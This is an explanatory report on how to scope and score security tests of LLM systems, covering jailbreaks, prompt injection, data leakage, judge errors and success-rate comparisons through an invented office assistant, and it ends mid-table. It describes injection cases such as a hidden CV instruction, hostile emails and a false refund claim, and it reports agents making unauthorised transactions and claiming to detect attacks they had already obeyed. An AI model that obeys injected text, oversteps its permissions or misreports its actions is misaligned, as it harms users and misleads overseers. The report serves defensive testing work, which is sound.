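# Security testing of large language model systems: what it is for and what counts as a pass

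## Four reasons to test, and the terms they share

Security testing of a large language model system means attacking it on purpose, under agreed conditions, to learn what a real attacker could make it do. A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Most organisations combine the model with written instructions, filters, data sources, tools such as a search engine or a mail client, and permissions that limit what the tools can access. The model and these additions together form an LLM system, and an attacker can target any part of it. A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent a harmful result, such as training that makes the model refuse certain requests, a filter, an access limit, or a person who must approve an action.

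Organisations run these tests for four main reasons: to decide whether to launch a system, to satisfy a regulator or customer, to monitor a system in use, and to respond to an incident. A result that serves one purpose can be useless for another. For example, a report that satisfied a customer's auditor is little help to a team checking whether it has fixed the vulnerability behind a later incident.

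An invented example makes the differences easier to follow. A company of 400 people gives its staff an office assistant that reads their email, searches the company's documents and can send messages in their names. It runs on a model rented from a supplier. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar assistant to explain how Microsoft's AI red team thinks about attacks. The assistant in the paper summarises email, and a scammer who writes to the user can get it to pass on a malicious link. The office assistant is a more attractive target because it can also search for information and send it to other people.

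### How an LLM system differs from ordinary software

The telephone network once carried its control signals on the same line as people's voices, so a caller could give it commands by whistling the right tones. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, recalls that the weakness lasted until AT&T redesigned its switches and a new standard moved the commands to a separate channel in the 1980s. LLMs have the same weakness because the developer's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's email all reach the model as one run of text. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in December 2025, explains that the model only predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), so it has no inherent way to tell instructions from data.

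Specialists disagree about how far the comparison with older flaws goes. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, likens the problem to the one behind SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form reaches a database as a command. David C considers that comparison dangerous, because database queries can be written in a way that guarantees data is never treated as an instruction, and LLMs may never have an equivalent. The owner of an LLM system then has to limit what the system can do when an attack succeeds, and if the remaining risk is still too great, an LLM may be the wrong tool for the job. Bullwinkel and colleagues are more hopeful. They expect these attacks to follow the same course as the buffer overflow, a notorious software flaw of the early 2000s that layered defences have largely, though never entirely, contained. For now, the two views have much the same implication for a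 tester, since both treat a repair as something that lowers the odds or the damage of an attack without ruling it out. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) adds that small code changes often remove ordinary security flaws, while many of the best-known weaknesses of AI systems have no known fix. A few flaws in ordinary computing also lack one, such as Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors.

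LLM systems also give different outputs on different runs. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software usually picks among them partly at random, so the same email can fool the office assistant on one run and fail on the next. A single trial will usually miss an attack that works once in fifty tries. Conventional flaws are usually reproducible and explainable, as Bullwinkel and colleagues point out, whereas a tester who gets one harmful response from a model doesn't know how likely it is to recur or why it happened. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, a guide from a software-security foundation, therefore advises testers to run each test several times and report rates instead of a single pass or fail.

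Another reason to test is that a supplier may change the model. According to NIST, separate organisations often collect the data, train the model, deploy it and build the application. The company with the office assistant writes the instructions and sets the permissions, but it rents the model. A new version may be vulnerable to an attack that the old one resisted, even if the company has changed nothing. This is why OWASP AI Exchange tells testers to match the model version, prompts, tools and permissions in production. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, covers updates as well as testing. According to a summary by the consultancy Management Solutions, *AI cybersecurity standard (ETSI EN 304 223)*, organisations are expected to treat a major update as a significant change to the system and reassess its security.

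### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and data leakage

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Suppose the office assistant has been instructed not to write verse. It refuses when an employee asks for a limerick, but writes one when the employee asks for a scene from a play in which a poet recites a limerick. In practice, people use jailbreaks for more serious requests. A universal jailbreak is one that works across many different forbidden requests.

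Prompt injection is text that makes an LLM system follow an attacker's instructions. In David C's example, a job candidate hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's CV-scoring system to approve it for interview, and the system does so. This injection is indirect because the candidate has no access to the system and plants the instruction in a document it will process. In a jailbreak, the attacker is normally the user, whereas an indirect injection works on a system whose user has done nothing wrong. The categories overlap because an attacker can use injection to deliver a jailbreak.

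Data leakage happens when a system discloses information to someone with no right to it. One of the simplest tests in the OWASP AI Exchange is to ask for John's phone number and check the answer for a series of digits. In the office, an employee might ask the assistant for the date of the summer party and also receive a note about a colleague's surprise leaving present, taken from a folder that only the personnel department may open. Jailbreaks and injections can cause leakage, but so can a badly set permission, even without an attacker.

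### What benchmarks, red teaming and penetration testing can find

Penetration testing is the oldest of the three methods. NCSC's *CHECK penetration testing* defines it as trying to breach some or all of a system's security "using the same tools and techniques as an adversary might". It is good at finding known kinds of flaw in the many ordinary components of LLM systems. In one case that Bullwinkel and colleagues describe, an AI application for processing video relied on an outdated software component, and a malicious video file could have given an attacker access to internal resources without tricking a model. The product's owners updated the component and isolated it from the network. A penetration test of the office assistant might find a search service that ignores access rights. It would probably miss an email whose wording alone redirects the assistant, unless the testers knew to look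 for one.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with a fixed scoring method. NAAIMES (2026), an international network for measuring and evaluating AI, says automated evaluations can be run at scale and consistently across models. The company could run the same 2,000 cases against the supplier's old and new models overnight and see which known attacks had started to work again. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces draft guidance of January 2026, recommends the method especially to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but says it "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives". A benchmark cannot detect failures for which nobody has yet written a test case.

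Red teaming is an open-ended search for failures by people or programs acting as attackers. It can find new kinds of harm and combinations of weaknesses that no list contains. In one operation, the Microsoft team combined several prompt injections with code execution to extract users' private data. Red teaming takes far more human effort than a benchmark, and the outcome depends on who is attacking and for how long. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) notes that the field has no consensus on scope, structure or assessment criteria, and reports the concern that some red teaming is done for show. Red-team findings can become new benchmark cases, which is one reason Bullwinkel and colleagues treat the two methods as complementary.

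Cybersecurity and AI red teaming specialists have been slow to combine their work. Sinha and colleagues compare 69 papers on conventional cyber red teaming with 99 on AI red teaming. None of the conventional teams reported exploiting an AI component. All of the AI teams did, but none reported scanning the system or analysing its ordinary vulnerabilities. Published papers may be a poor guide to what working teams do, but reporting habits are unlikely to explain a gap that complete. Sinha and colleagues want the two professions to merge because attackers target the weakest part of a system, whether or not it is AI. Their opponents reply that AI is fundamentally different from other software, and that cybersecurity habits would impose the wrong structure on a young field. For the office assistant, the argument for merging looks stronger because an attack might begin with a sentence in an email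 and end at a misconfigured file store.

### Four decisions and the price of getting them wrong

Before launch, the head of IT in the example, or whoever else answers for the risk, must decide whether to release the system or hold it. That person needs evidence about the assistant as staff will use it, covering everyday work as well as attacks. Failing to forward a routine invoice, for example, is a false refusal, and enough of those make the assistant worthless. If the head of IT wrongly passes the assistant, all 400 mailboxes are exposed on the first day. David C suggests judging the damage by imagining that the attacker has direct access to every tool the system can call. Wrongly holding the assistant back delays the launch and leaves staff doing work it would have saved them. Employees without an approved assistant may also start pasting company documents into an unapproved one.

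Regulators, certification bodies and customers' purchasing departments decide whether to certify or refuse. They did not see the test, so they need evidence that an outsider can check, with a named version of the system, a written method and testers who have no stake in the result. UKHSA's *Penetration testing*, a rule for the UK Health Security Agency's own development teams, requires "qualified, independent testers", and NCSC assures the companies that test public-sector systems and critical national infrastructure under its CHECK scheme. ETSI makes testing one of thirteen principles in its AI standard and has a companion document on assessing conformity. A wrong certificate harms buyers who rely on it without having seen the report. A wrong refusal shuts a sound product out of a contract or a market, and if the fault was missing paperwork, the supplier then spends money without making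 anybody safer.

Once the assistant is live, the company's security team has to keep deciding whether to leave it running or intervene, for example by switching off one tool or taking the whole system down. Evidence gathered for the launch goes out of date, so the team needs recent test results and records of real use. David C advises logging tool calls and possibly the model's full input and output, because attackers usually have to refine an attack and their failed attempts leave traces. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) describes the two errors any detector can make. A false positive blocks a harmless request or raises a needless alert, and a false negative lets a real attack through. The team can make the same errors when it decides whether to intervene. It can interrupt 400 people's work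 over nothing, or leave the assistant running while an intruder reads the mail for weeks. If it interrupts work needlessly too often, colleagues will stop taking its alarms seriously.

Suppose an outsider's email has made the assistant forward a confidential contract. The person leading the response must decide whether to close the incident or keep working, usually while lawyers and the affected client wait. The lead needs to know how the attack got through, whether the same email still works against the repaired system, and whether reworded versions do. The last question is the hardest to answer. David C warns that an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways and get past any filter that looks for known phrases. Sinha and colleagues propose recording an unfixable weakness as a class, and each particular attack as a separate vulnerability within it. A team can then accurately record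 the attack it suffered as closed while the class stays open. If the lead closes the incident too early, the attacker may return better informed after everyone has stopped looking. Continuing to investigate a sound repair keeps the assistant offline and ties up the people who would handle the next incident.

### From decision to test

A test informs a decision by supporting a claim about the system, but testers often leave that claim unstated. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that a judge (a person, a rule or another model) counts as successful. In their example, jailbreak T succeeds in 65% of attempts and jailbreak C in 40%. These rates describe attempts already made, while calling T the better jailbreak is a claim about future attempts. Similarly, a medical trial in which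 65% of patients survive on a new treatment and 40% on the standard one supports a claim about future patients. If the trial counted survival at two years in one group and at three years in the other, the comparison would be invalid however many patients took part. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that this kind of mistake is common in red-teaming studies, because researchers move quickly from a vague notion of safety to a set of attacks and a judge without settling what the resulting number measures.

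The remedy is to work forward from the purpose. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft of August, does this in general form, with a four-stage method that builds an assessment out of an organisation's own objectives. For security testing, the path from purpose to test has six links. For the launch of the office assistant they might run as follows:

1. The decision: release the assistant to all 400 employees, or hold it.
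2. The claim that the evidence has to support: an outsider who can do nothing but send email cannot get the assistant to pass a company document to anyone outside the company.
3. The scope: the assistant with its production model, filters and permissions, facing an attacker who has no account. Dishonest employees are out of scope, so a pass is no evidence about them.
4. The test: red teaming on a copy of the system stocked with invented documents, with several runs of each attack, and a penetration test of the mail and search services.
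5. The passing mark, which is the result, fixed in advance, that the system must reach: no document gets out, and false refusals stay under an agreed ceiling.
6. The date of the next test: six months away, or sooner if the supplier changes the model or the company gives the assistant a new tool.

Conventional practice already includes retesting. NCSC guidance reproduced by Cybertzar describes a penetration test as a snapshot of a system on the day of the test, and UKHSA requires a new test at least every year and after any significant architectural change. This schedule assumes that the owner knows when the system has changed. A company that rents its model can count on knowing only if the supplier has agreed to give notice of changes.

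## Deriving the scope from the goal

The scope of a security test defines which parts of the system to attack, which outcomes to forbid, what the attacker can do, which configuration to test, and how widely and deeply to search. Changing any of these can turn a failure into a pass, even if the product stays the same. For example, a company that wants its office assistant to pass can leave incoming email out of the scope, but the report will then be nearly useless, even though it is accurate.

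### The system boundary and the forbidden outcomes

The narrowest boundary includes only the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model in September, describes jailbreak tests of this kind, run without the filters that protect the finished product. OpenAI notes that these tests measure one layer of the defence. A wider boundary includes the whole application, with its instructions, filters and data sources. OWASP AI Exchange tells testers to send their attacks to the system's interface instead of straight to the model, so that the filters are tested too. The widest boundary adds live tools. Without a working mail tool, the office assistant can only write that it has forwarded a contract, and testers can't find out whether the mail server would have blocked the message.

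Whether a system passes can depend on which parts of it are tested. Suppose a junior employee asks the assistant about salaries, the search service returns a file that only the personnel department may open, and the model declines to use it. A tester who reads only the assistant's answers records a pass. By the standard in OWASP AI Exchange, the search service has failed because it gave the model a file the employee may not open. The guide also advises testers to call the tools directly, bypassing the model. A rule that exists only in the model's instructions gives no protection once an injection has succeeded.

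Which outcomes are forbidden depends on the business. In one of the guide's examples, a car dealer's chatbot quotes a price, and the harm depends on whether the quote is legally binding. Testers can set aside attacks whose success the owner would accept, but should keep them in case the owner becomes less tolerant.

IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidance from Singapore's communications and media regulator, describes how Changi Airport decided what to test in AskMax, a chatbot that answers travellers' questions. The airport and a testing firm, Prism Eval, started from three concerns: user safety, public trust and the airport's reputation. They turned these into six categories of forbidden behaviour, including misinformation, hate and illegal activities. Data leakage was not one of them, which may be reasonable for a chatbot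 that directs people to the check-in desks, but the same list would miss the main danger of the office assistant.

### The attacker and the way in

The scope has to describe an attacker's access, skill and budget. The attacker might be an outsider who can only send email or an employee with an account, and might be a specialist who writes new jailbreaks or someone who copies them from a forum.

One of OpenAI's tests shows how much the choice of attacker can matter. It uses a fixed set of jailbreak prompts written by attacker models that were instructed to defeat earlier OpenAI models. On the prompts about high-risk biology, GPT-5.6 Sol refused to give unsafe help 5.8% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra refused 97.3% of the time. OpenAI warns that GPT-5.6 Sol's score does not represent its performance on real traffic, because the prompts were designed to beat models like it. The attacker's budget,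 meaning the number of attempts allowed, also matters. In another test, OpenAI counts a model as successful at a budget of *n* attempts only if it withstands all *n*, so passing at a budget of five is very different from passing at a budget of 500.

Access includes the channel through which an attack arrives. OpenAI tests both indirect prompt injection and direct prompt injection, in which the user types the hostile instruction. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that about 0.05% of direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded, compared with 3.77% of indirect ones. If those rates held for the office assistant, a tester who made 100 attempts through the chat window would most likely see no successes, while one who planted 100 attacks in emails could expect about four.

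GPT-6 Astra narrowed the gap but did not close it. OpenAI reports that it withstood 99.99% of direct attacks and 99.79% of indirect ones, so about one in 10,000 direct attacks and one in 480 indirect attacks succeeded.

The direct and indirect tests use different attacks, so the channel may not explain the whole difference in results. The attacks also came from GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, whose injections OpenAI had used to train GPT-5.6. A model may do worse against an attacker it has not trained against. When the security firm Gray Swan tried its own collection of 1,810 indirect attacks on Astra, the estimated success rate was 8.5% with 15 attempts per scenario. The extra attempts explain some of that rate, and the unfamiliar attacks may explain more of it. Results also vary by product surface, and VentureBeat reports that Anthropic publishes separate figures for four surfaces.

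For the office assistant, the main concern is email. OWASP AI Exchange estimates the likelihood of an indirect injection from how easily an attacker can alter data unnoticed before it enters the system. An attacker can add text to an inbox by sending one message, whereas altering a company database may require a break-in.

### Configuration, breadth and depth

An owner who tests with every safeguard on learns what an attacker could achieve today. Repeating the test with one safeguard off shows how much the system depends on that safeguard. OpenAI made this comparison for a policy telling the model when to stop and ask for the user's approval, using office tasks with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions was 38.0% without the policy and 7.4% with it. The tests looked for harmful mistakes in general, so they are only a rough guide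 to deliberate attacks.

GPT-5.6 Luna had a slightly higher overall rate of bad outcomes than Sol without the policy (19.7% against 18.8%), but a slightly lower rate with it (7.2% against 8.0%). These differences are small and could be noise, but a company that intends to run the policy should still choose its model based on results obtained with the policy.

Testers must also choose between production, the system that people use, and staging, a copy kept for trials. A successful attack on staging harms nobody, but the copy may lack a permission or a filter that the real system has. Production has the real settings, but an attack there could expose real mail. One compromise is to put a dummy mailbox of invented documents into production and attack only that.

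In either place, the test material should enter the system by its normal route. OWASP AI Exchange recommends feeding a hostile document through the system's own import process instead of pasting it into the prompt, and then checking that the search service finds it. Otherwise a tester may credit the model with resisting an attack that never reached it. The guide also tells testers to confirm that each safeguard works under normal conditions before they attack it. If the assistant's approval step has never worked, a successful attack doesn't show that an attacker could defeat a working one.

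The scope should also name the model version, because "the current model" can refer to a different model by the time a slow test ends. For example, OpenAI followed the Astra card of September with the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) in November.

Testers have to split their budget between breadth and depth. IMDA defines breadth as the range of topics, input complexity and user intentions that a test covers. Depth comes from repeating tests, trying subtle variations and edge cases, and looking at the best and worst scores as well as the average. If the budget doesn't cover repeating every test, IMDA suggests running everything once and repeating a smaller set, such as the prompts that produced borderline results. This is sensible for ordinary quality problems but riskier for security, because an attack that works one time in 27 may fail cleanly on the first run and never be selected for repetition.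 OWASP AI Exchange adds that testers should set their minimum coverage beforehand and report any threat they left untested as a finding.

### How Singapore's Starter Kit selects and grades risks

No organisation can test for everything. IMDA begins with five risks common in LLM applications: inaccuracy, biased decisions, undesirable content, data leakage and vulnerability to adversarial prompts. To narrow these down, it suggests that an organisation either rate each risk in a comprehensive framework for its own application, or start from what matters to the people who run the system and the people it affects. IMDA considers the first approach more reassuring when the stakes are high. The second is often faster, but the organisation may have to justify its choices later.

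To make the selection, the organisation lists the common ways people will use the system, checks which of the five risks apply to each, and decides which of those risks are material, meaning high or medium. A risk is generally material if bad output could have legal consequences or damage the organisation's reputation. Effects on safety, people's life opportunities, society or national security can also make it material.

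CREX, a startup whose software estimates hotels' carbon emissions from invoices and electricity bills, went through this exercise. It worried first about errors in the figures, then about manipulation, such as somebody prompting the system to report zero emissions, and then about leaks of customers' data. CREX thereby identified a forbidden outcome, a false report of zero emissions, that a general list of security threats would probably not include.

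For a finer grading, IMDA lists four factors that affect severity and six that affect likelihood. The right-hand column below applies them to the office assistant.

| IMDA's factor | What it covers | The office assistant |
|---|---|---|
| *Severity:* high-stakes domain | Possible harm to health, safety or life opportunities | Low for most mail, higher for personnel files |
| Stakeholder impact | Everyone affected, including non-users and vulnerable people | Clients and job applicants as well as staff |
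| Deployment environment | Internal or external use | Internal, which lowers the grade |
| Connected systems | Whether a successful attack can spread | Mail and document search, which raise it |
| *Likelihood:* human oversight | Whether output triggers actions without a person's review | High if it can send mail unapproved |
| Volume of outputs | Whether reviewers can keep up | 400 people's mail, too much to review closely |
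| Testing of the underlying model | What the developer's results show | Depends on what the supplier publishes |
| Fine-tuning | Whether further training may have weakened safeguards | None, since the company rents a standard model |
| Open-endedness | Whether users can enter anything they like | High |
| Complexity | Whether tasks need several steps or the reading of ambiguous requests | Medium to high |

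IMDA gives the factors no weights, so two careful people could grade the same system differently. The entry on deployment environment is the most likely to mislead. In IMDA's example of a medical chatbot, data leakage and adversarial prompts "could be less of a concern" because the application is for internal use. That makes sense if only staff can put text into the system. The office assistant is also internal, but it reads whatever strangers send. Someone who graded it mainly by its users would give low priority to the attack it is most exposed to.

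The factor for connected systems partly corrects this, but it concerns how far the damage spreads after a successful attack. None of the six likelihood factors deals directly with text from outsiders. A company using the Starter Kit for security would benefit from adding that question from OWASP AI Exchange. OWASP AI Exchange also warns against dismissing a rare, high-impact outcome just because testers have seldom seen it. Multiplying a low likelihood by a high severity can place such an outcome in the middle of a list, where it is easy to overlook.

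### Planning in two OWASP guides

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (October 2026) divides the work into eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. The OWASP AI Exchange also has eight steps: defining the objectives and scope, studying the system, identifying threats, writing attack scenarios, running the tests, assessing the risks, deciding what to repair and retesting the repairs.

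The manual and the AI Exchange both put a good deal of preparation before the first attack. The manual's sequence resembles a real intrusion, in which an attacker looks around, finds the ways in, breaks in and tries to stay. Persistence deserves its own phase in a system with memory or stored documents, because a hostile instruction there can outlast the conversation that introduced it. The AI Exchange's sequence is closer to ordinary risk management. Its first step ties the objectives to the organisation's needs, compliance duties and handling of risk, and retesting repairs is a separate step.

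The AI Exchange is the better starting point for deriving a scope from a goal because it starts with the goal, and everything after that can be checked against it. Reconnaissance and mapping are then useful for correcting the draft scope. The company might plan to test email and discover that the assistant also reads calendar invitations, which outsiders can send too. If the scope cannot change at that stage, the testers will have to leave a possible attack route untested.

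### One assistant, four scopes

The table applies each of the four goals to the office assistant. In the compliance column, a large client has asked for evidence that its files are safe. The incident column covers the stolen contract.

| | Launch | Compliance | In use | Incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Can an outsider's email get a company document out? | Can anyone without permission get the client's files? | Do known attacks work again? | Does the attack still work, in any wording? |
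| System boundary | Whole assistant with working mail and search tools | Whole assistant and the access rights on the client's folders | Whole assistant as it runs that day | The path from incoming mail to the sending tool |
| Forbidden outcomes | Any company document reaches an outsider | A client file reaches an outsider or the wrong employee | Any failure from an earlier test recurs | Any document leaves by the attacker's route |
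| Attacker | Outsider with no account and several days to spend | The same outsider, and an employee from another project | A program that replays earlier attacks | Someone who knows the original attack and the repair |
| Configuration | Staging copy with production settings, safeguards on | A named version that stays fixed during the test | Production, with a dummy mailbox | The old and repaired versions, with the new filter on and off |
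| Breadth and depth | Wide, with several runs of each attack | Every requirement in the contract, with records for an outsider to check | A short list, run often | One class of attack, with many rewordings and repeats |

A thorough launch report would not satisfy the client, because the launch test leaves out dishonest employees and the client cares a great deal about an employee on a rival's project. The company could widen the launch test to serve both purposes, which sometimes saves money, but it would then have to pay for independent testers and formal records before it knew whether the assistant was any good.

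Monitoring uses the shallowest test because the test has to run often without disrupting anyone. It covers a short list of old attacks, so it would be a poor basis for a launch decision.

The incident test is almost the reverse, with a narrow scope and a great deal of effort within it. Although nobody plans to use the assistant without the new filter, running the test with the filter off shows whether the team has also removed the permission that let the contract leak. If the permission is still there, the filter is the only protection against an attacker obtaining another contract.

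### Risks that nobody has listed

All four scopes start from harms that somebody has already thought of. A serious objection to the whole method is that attackers can pursue harms that aren't on the list. Carefully grading the risks can even make this problem worse, because a team that has tested the top-ranked ones will feel that it has tested enough.

The usual reply is to reserve part of the budget for open-ended search. IMDA distinguishes this from targeted red teaming, which pursues risks chosen in advance. Since nobody can fully define the scope of an open-ended search, IMDA focuses on who does the searching. It suggests a mix of AI specialists, subject experts and ordinary users, with different backgrounds and levels of seniority.

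The reply works better for unknown ways of causing a known harm, which are a good target for automation, than for unknown harms. At Changi Airport, Prism Eval's tool wrote attacks, scored AskMax's responses and refined its next attempts. This process can uncover cases that people would struggle to invent. But the tool's attacks were directed at six given categories, so it was unlikely to discover a seventh.

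Finding an unknown harm takes someone who can recognise it. A payroll clerk trying out the office assistant might notice that its summary of the file names in a shared folder reveals who is about to lose their job. No document has left the company, so the launch test would record no failure. An expert in prompt injection might see nothing wrong with the same summary.

IMDA does not say how much of the budget to reserve for open-ended testing, and no single share would suit all four goals. A new product with many tools justifies a large share, because the list of known harms is mostly guesswork. A compliance test has less room, since the client needs results it can compare with its requirements. Suppose the company has 20 tester-days before launch and keeps five for open-ended work. It gives up a quarter of its planned testing for a search that may find nothing, and it should decide beforehand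 what happens if the search finds a serious problem on the last day. Such a discovery should be able to reopen the scope and delay the launch, because if it can only go into an appendix, the five days would be better used testing for the known harms.

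## Deciding whether a single attack succeeded

After a tester runs 1,000 attacks on the office assistant, a judge has to use the record of what the assistant wrote and did to mark each attack as a success or a failure. Reasonable judges can disagree. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers a request for fake news with an obviously joking headline about a pizza-powered Tesla and a note that the story is false. A judge that looks only for refusals counts this as a success for the attacker, while a person might say it could not harm anybody.

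### Four criteria for success

The loosest criterion counts an attack as successful if the model did not refuse. This is easy to apply, since a program can search the response for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". But a model can agree to a request and then fail to carry it out. One model tested by Wan and colleagues agreed to explain how to make a bomb and then gave a recipe for sauce. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) sorts such responses into those unrelated to the request, those too fragmentary to help, and those whose instructions are wrong or unworkable.

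A stricter criterion is that the model did what the attacker asked. This rules out the sauce example, but it still counts answers to harmless requests as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 supposedly harmful requests and found questions such as how the subscription model of adult websites works. Of the ten requests about political activities, they thought that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering seven might break it, and answering two would be fine.

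An even stricter test requires that the output could cause harm. This is closer to what a system's owner fears, but judging it takes knowledge of the subject. Wan and colleagues point out that an annotator who can tell whether a piece of code would work may still accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) found that attacks that get past a model's safeguards tend to make its answers less useful, and so potentially less harmful. According to *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), this loss shrinks substantially as models become more capable, so testers can't assume that a jailbroken answer from a current model is useless.

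Wan and colleagues used a compromise for their own labels. For requests about weapons or hacking, a response counted as a success if it gave steps towards the goal, even if the steps would not work. For fake news or insults, the content had to be plausibly harmful, so obvious jokes did not count.

For a system with tools, a fourth criterion is whether it took a forbidden action. If the office assistant sends a contract to a stranger, the attack has succeeded, whatever the assistant wrote about it.

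### What a program can check

Agents, meaning LLM systems that act through tools, leave logs of their actions, and a program can often check the log to determine whether an attack succeeded. In *Beyond Instruction Override*, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) tested agents on tasks such as settling a dispute over a damaged item. The seller's platform had authorised a refund of $899.99, and the buyer's evidence contained a false claim meant to raise it to $1,074.99. A program checked how much the agent refunded. When the harm lay in free text, such as the body of an email, the program extracted that text and an LLM answered a yes-or-no question about it. Human annotators agreed with the automatic scores in 97.2% of the judgements they checked.

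Logs can't show whether text is harmful in itself, such as whether a set of instructions is dangerous. The office assistant needs checks of both its logs and its text, because the mail server's log shows whether a file left the company, but not whether the assistant paraphrased the contract in a message without an attachment.

Mechanical checks can be too strict. AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, counts an attack as successful only if the agent completes the attacker's goal with the right details, so an agent that tries to pay the attacker but gets the account number wrong passes the test. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) criticises four of the five benchmarks it reviews for rigid checks of this kind, which it says miss many real successes. In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) rescored AgentDojo results for ten models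 to count such failed attempts as successes. Without their defence in place, six models' success rates did not change, and the largest increase was 5.4 percentage points. The effect matters more when the rate is low, as with GPT-5.4 mini, whose rate with the defence rose from 7.7% to 12.3%. Since an attack that fails on a detail may succeed on another try, a security team should look at both the strict rate and the rate that includes failed attempts.

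An agent's account of what it did is weaker evidence than the log. *COPEX* (2026), a benchmark for agents, instructs its judge to count a forbidden tool call as a successful attack even if the agent then says it detected an injection. *LivePI* (2026) asks its judge separately whether the attack influenced the agent and whether it achieved the attacker's goal. It also tells the judge not to count hostile text merely because it appears in an email the agent has read.

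COPEX's judge counts unclear attempts as failed attacks, which is tolerable for comparing models but poor for deciding whether to launch. Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, found that testing tools routinely record an attack as failed when the judge could not evaluate it, for example because a provider's filter had blocked the response. They expect real successes to be more common among blocked and truncated responses than among others. If so, recording these attacks as failed makes the system look safer than it is. They propose a third verdict, "unscoreable", reported separately.

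*ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within the limits of an assignment, uses a program to check for violations and a judge to review the remaining runs. The violations the program confirms give a lower bound on the violation rate. If the program confirms violations in 3% of runs and the judge flags 10% of the rest, the lower bound is 3% and the combined rate is 3% + (97% × 10%) = 12.7%. *ScopeBench* reports both rates because its judge tended to flag too many runs.

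### Eight judges and the same responses

To find out how much the choice of judge matters in practice, Wan and colleagues first reviewed 76 papers on red teaming. Only five had developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left it to the judging model.

The researchers put 520 harmful requests to Llama-2 and Llama-3, Meta models released in 2023 and 2024, using an attack that adds machine-generated text to each request. Eight judges taken from the papers then each marked all 1,040 responses. One was a list of refusal phrases, three were classifiers (models trained to sort text into categories), and four were prompts asking GPT-4o for a verdict. One of the researchers also labelled every response by hand.

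On the 520 responses from Llama-3, the success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7% depending on the judge, compared with 5.0% by the human labels. All eight judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 responses, rejecting 918 and accepting 10. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 successes that the human annotator had found.

Two judges disagreed about which model was weaker:

| Judge | Llama-2 | Llama-3 |
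|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 3.5% | 7.7% |
| Human annotator | 4.2% | 5.0% |

The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of Llama-3's 26 successes, nearly all of them misinformation such as fake news and fake reviews. OpenAI's tool flagged 32 apparent refusals, mostly of requests about bombs and other weapons. After Wan and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons, only OpenAI's tool showed a statistically significant difference between the models. The human labels showed no significant difference.

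The measured success rate also depends on the scoring cutoff. One judge rated harm from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 or more as successes gave a rate of 4.6%, while counting only scores of 5, as some papers do, gave 1.3%.

The models are old and there was only one annotator, so the success rates are of little use today. The evidence about judges is stronger, because all eight scored the same text. The choice of judge seems to matter less when two attacks differ greatly in success rate. Wan and colleagues tried a second, much more powerful attack that disables refusal inside the model, and every judge gave it a success rate at least 58 percentage points higher than the first attack's. A gap of two or three points may disappear with a different judge.

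*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automatic safety judges with 6,642 human labels and found that the judges were right only slightly more often than a coin toss. However, people labelled only responses that another automatic judge had already flagged. This left out most of the easy refusals, so the result is better evidence about disputed cases than about the judges' overall accuracy. Adding more judges would not reliably settle disputes, because on some kinds of request the judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong.

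### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two success rates are comparable only if they measure the same thing and both do so accurately. If one study counts every response that isn't a refusal and another counts only workable instructions, their rates measure different things, even if neither judge makes mistakes. The same is true if one rate is based on a single attempt per request and the other on the best of several hundred. A definition of success can also be precise but have nothing to do with safety. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of defining an undesirable response as any that contains the word "hibiscus".

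A comparison of two systems can be inaccurate even when the same judge scores both, because the judge may make different mistakes on each. In one example, exactly half of all attacks succeed against each system, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both, but it reports a success rate of 46% for one and 60% for the other. This happens if the judge catches 76% of successes and mistakes 16% of failures for successes on the first system, but catches 90% and mistakes 30% on the second.

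The office assistant's owner could run into this problem when the supplier replaces the model. If the new model gives longer explanations when it refuses, a judge that reacts to alarming words may count more attacks as successful even though the assistant is no less secure. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the judge's errors separately for each system and each method of attack.

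### How judge errors distort the rate

A judge's sensitivity is the share of real successes it catches, and its false-positive rate is the share of failures it wrongly flags as successes. Suppose 20 of 1,000 attacks succeed, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 30%.

| | Flagged as success | Marked as failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 18 | 2 | 20 |
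| Real failures | 294 | 686 | 980 |
| Total | 312 | 688 | 1,000 |

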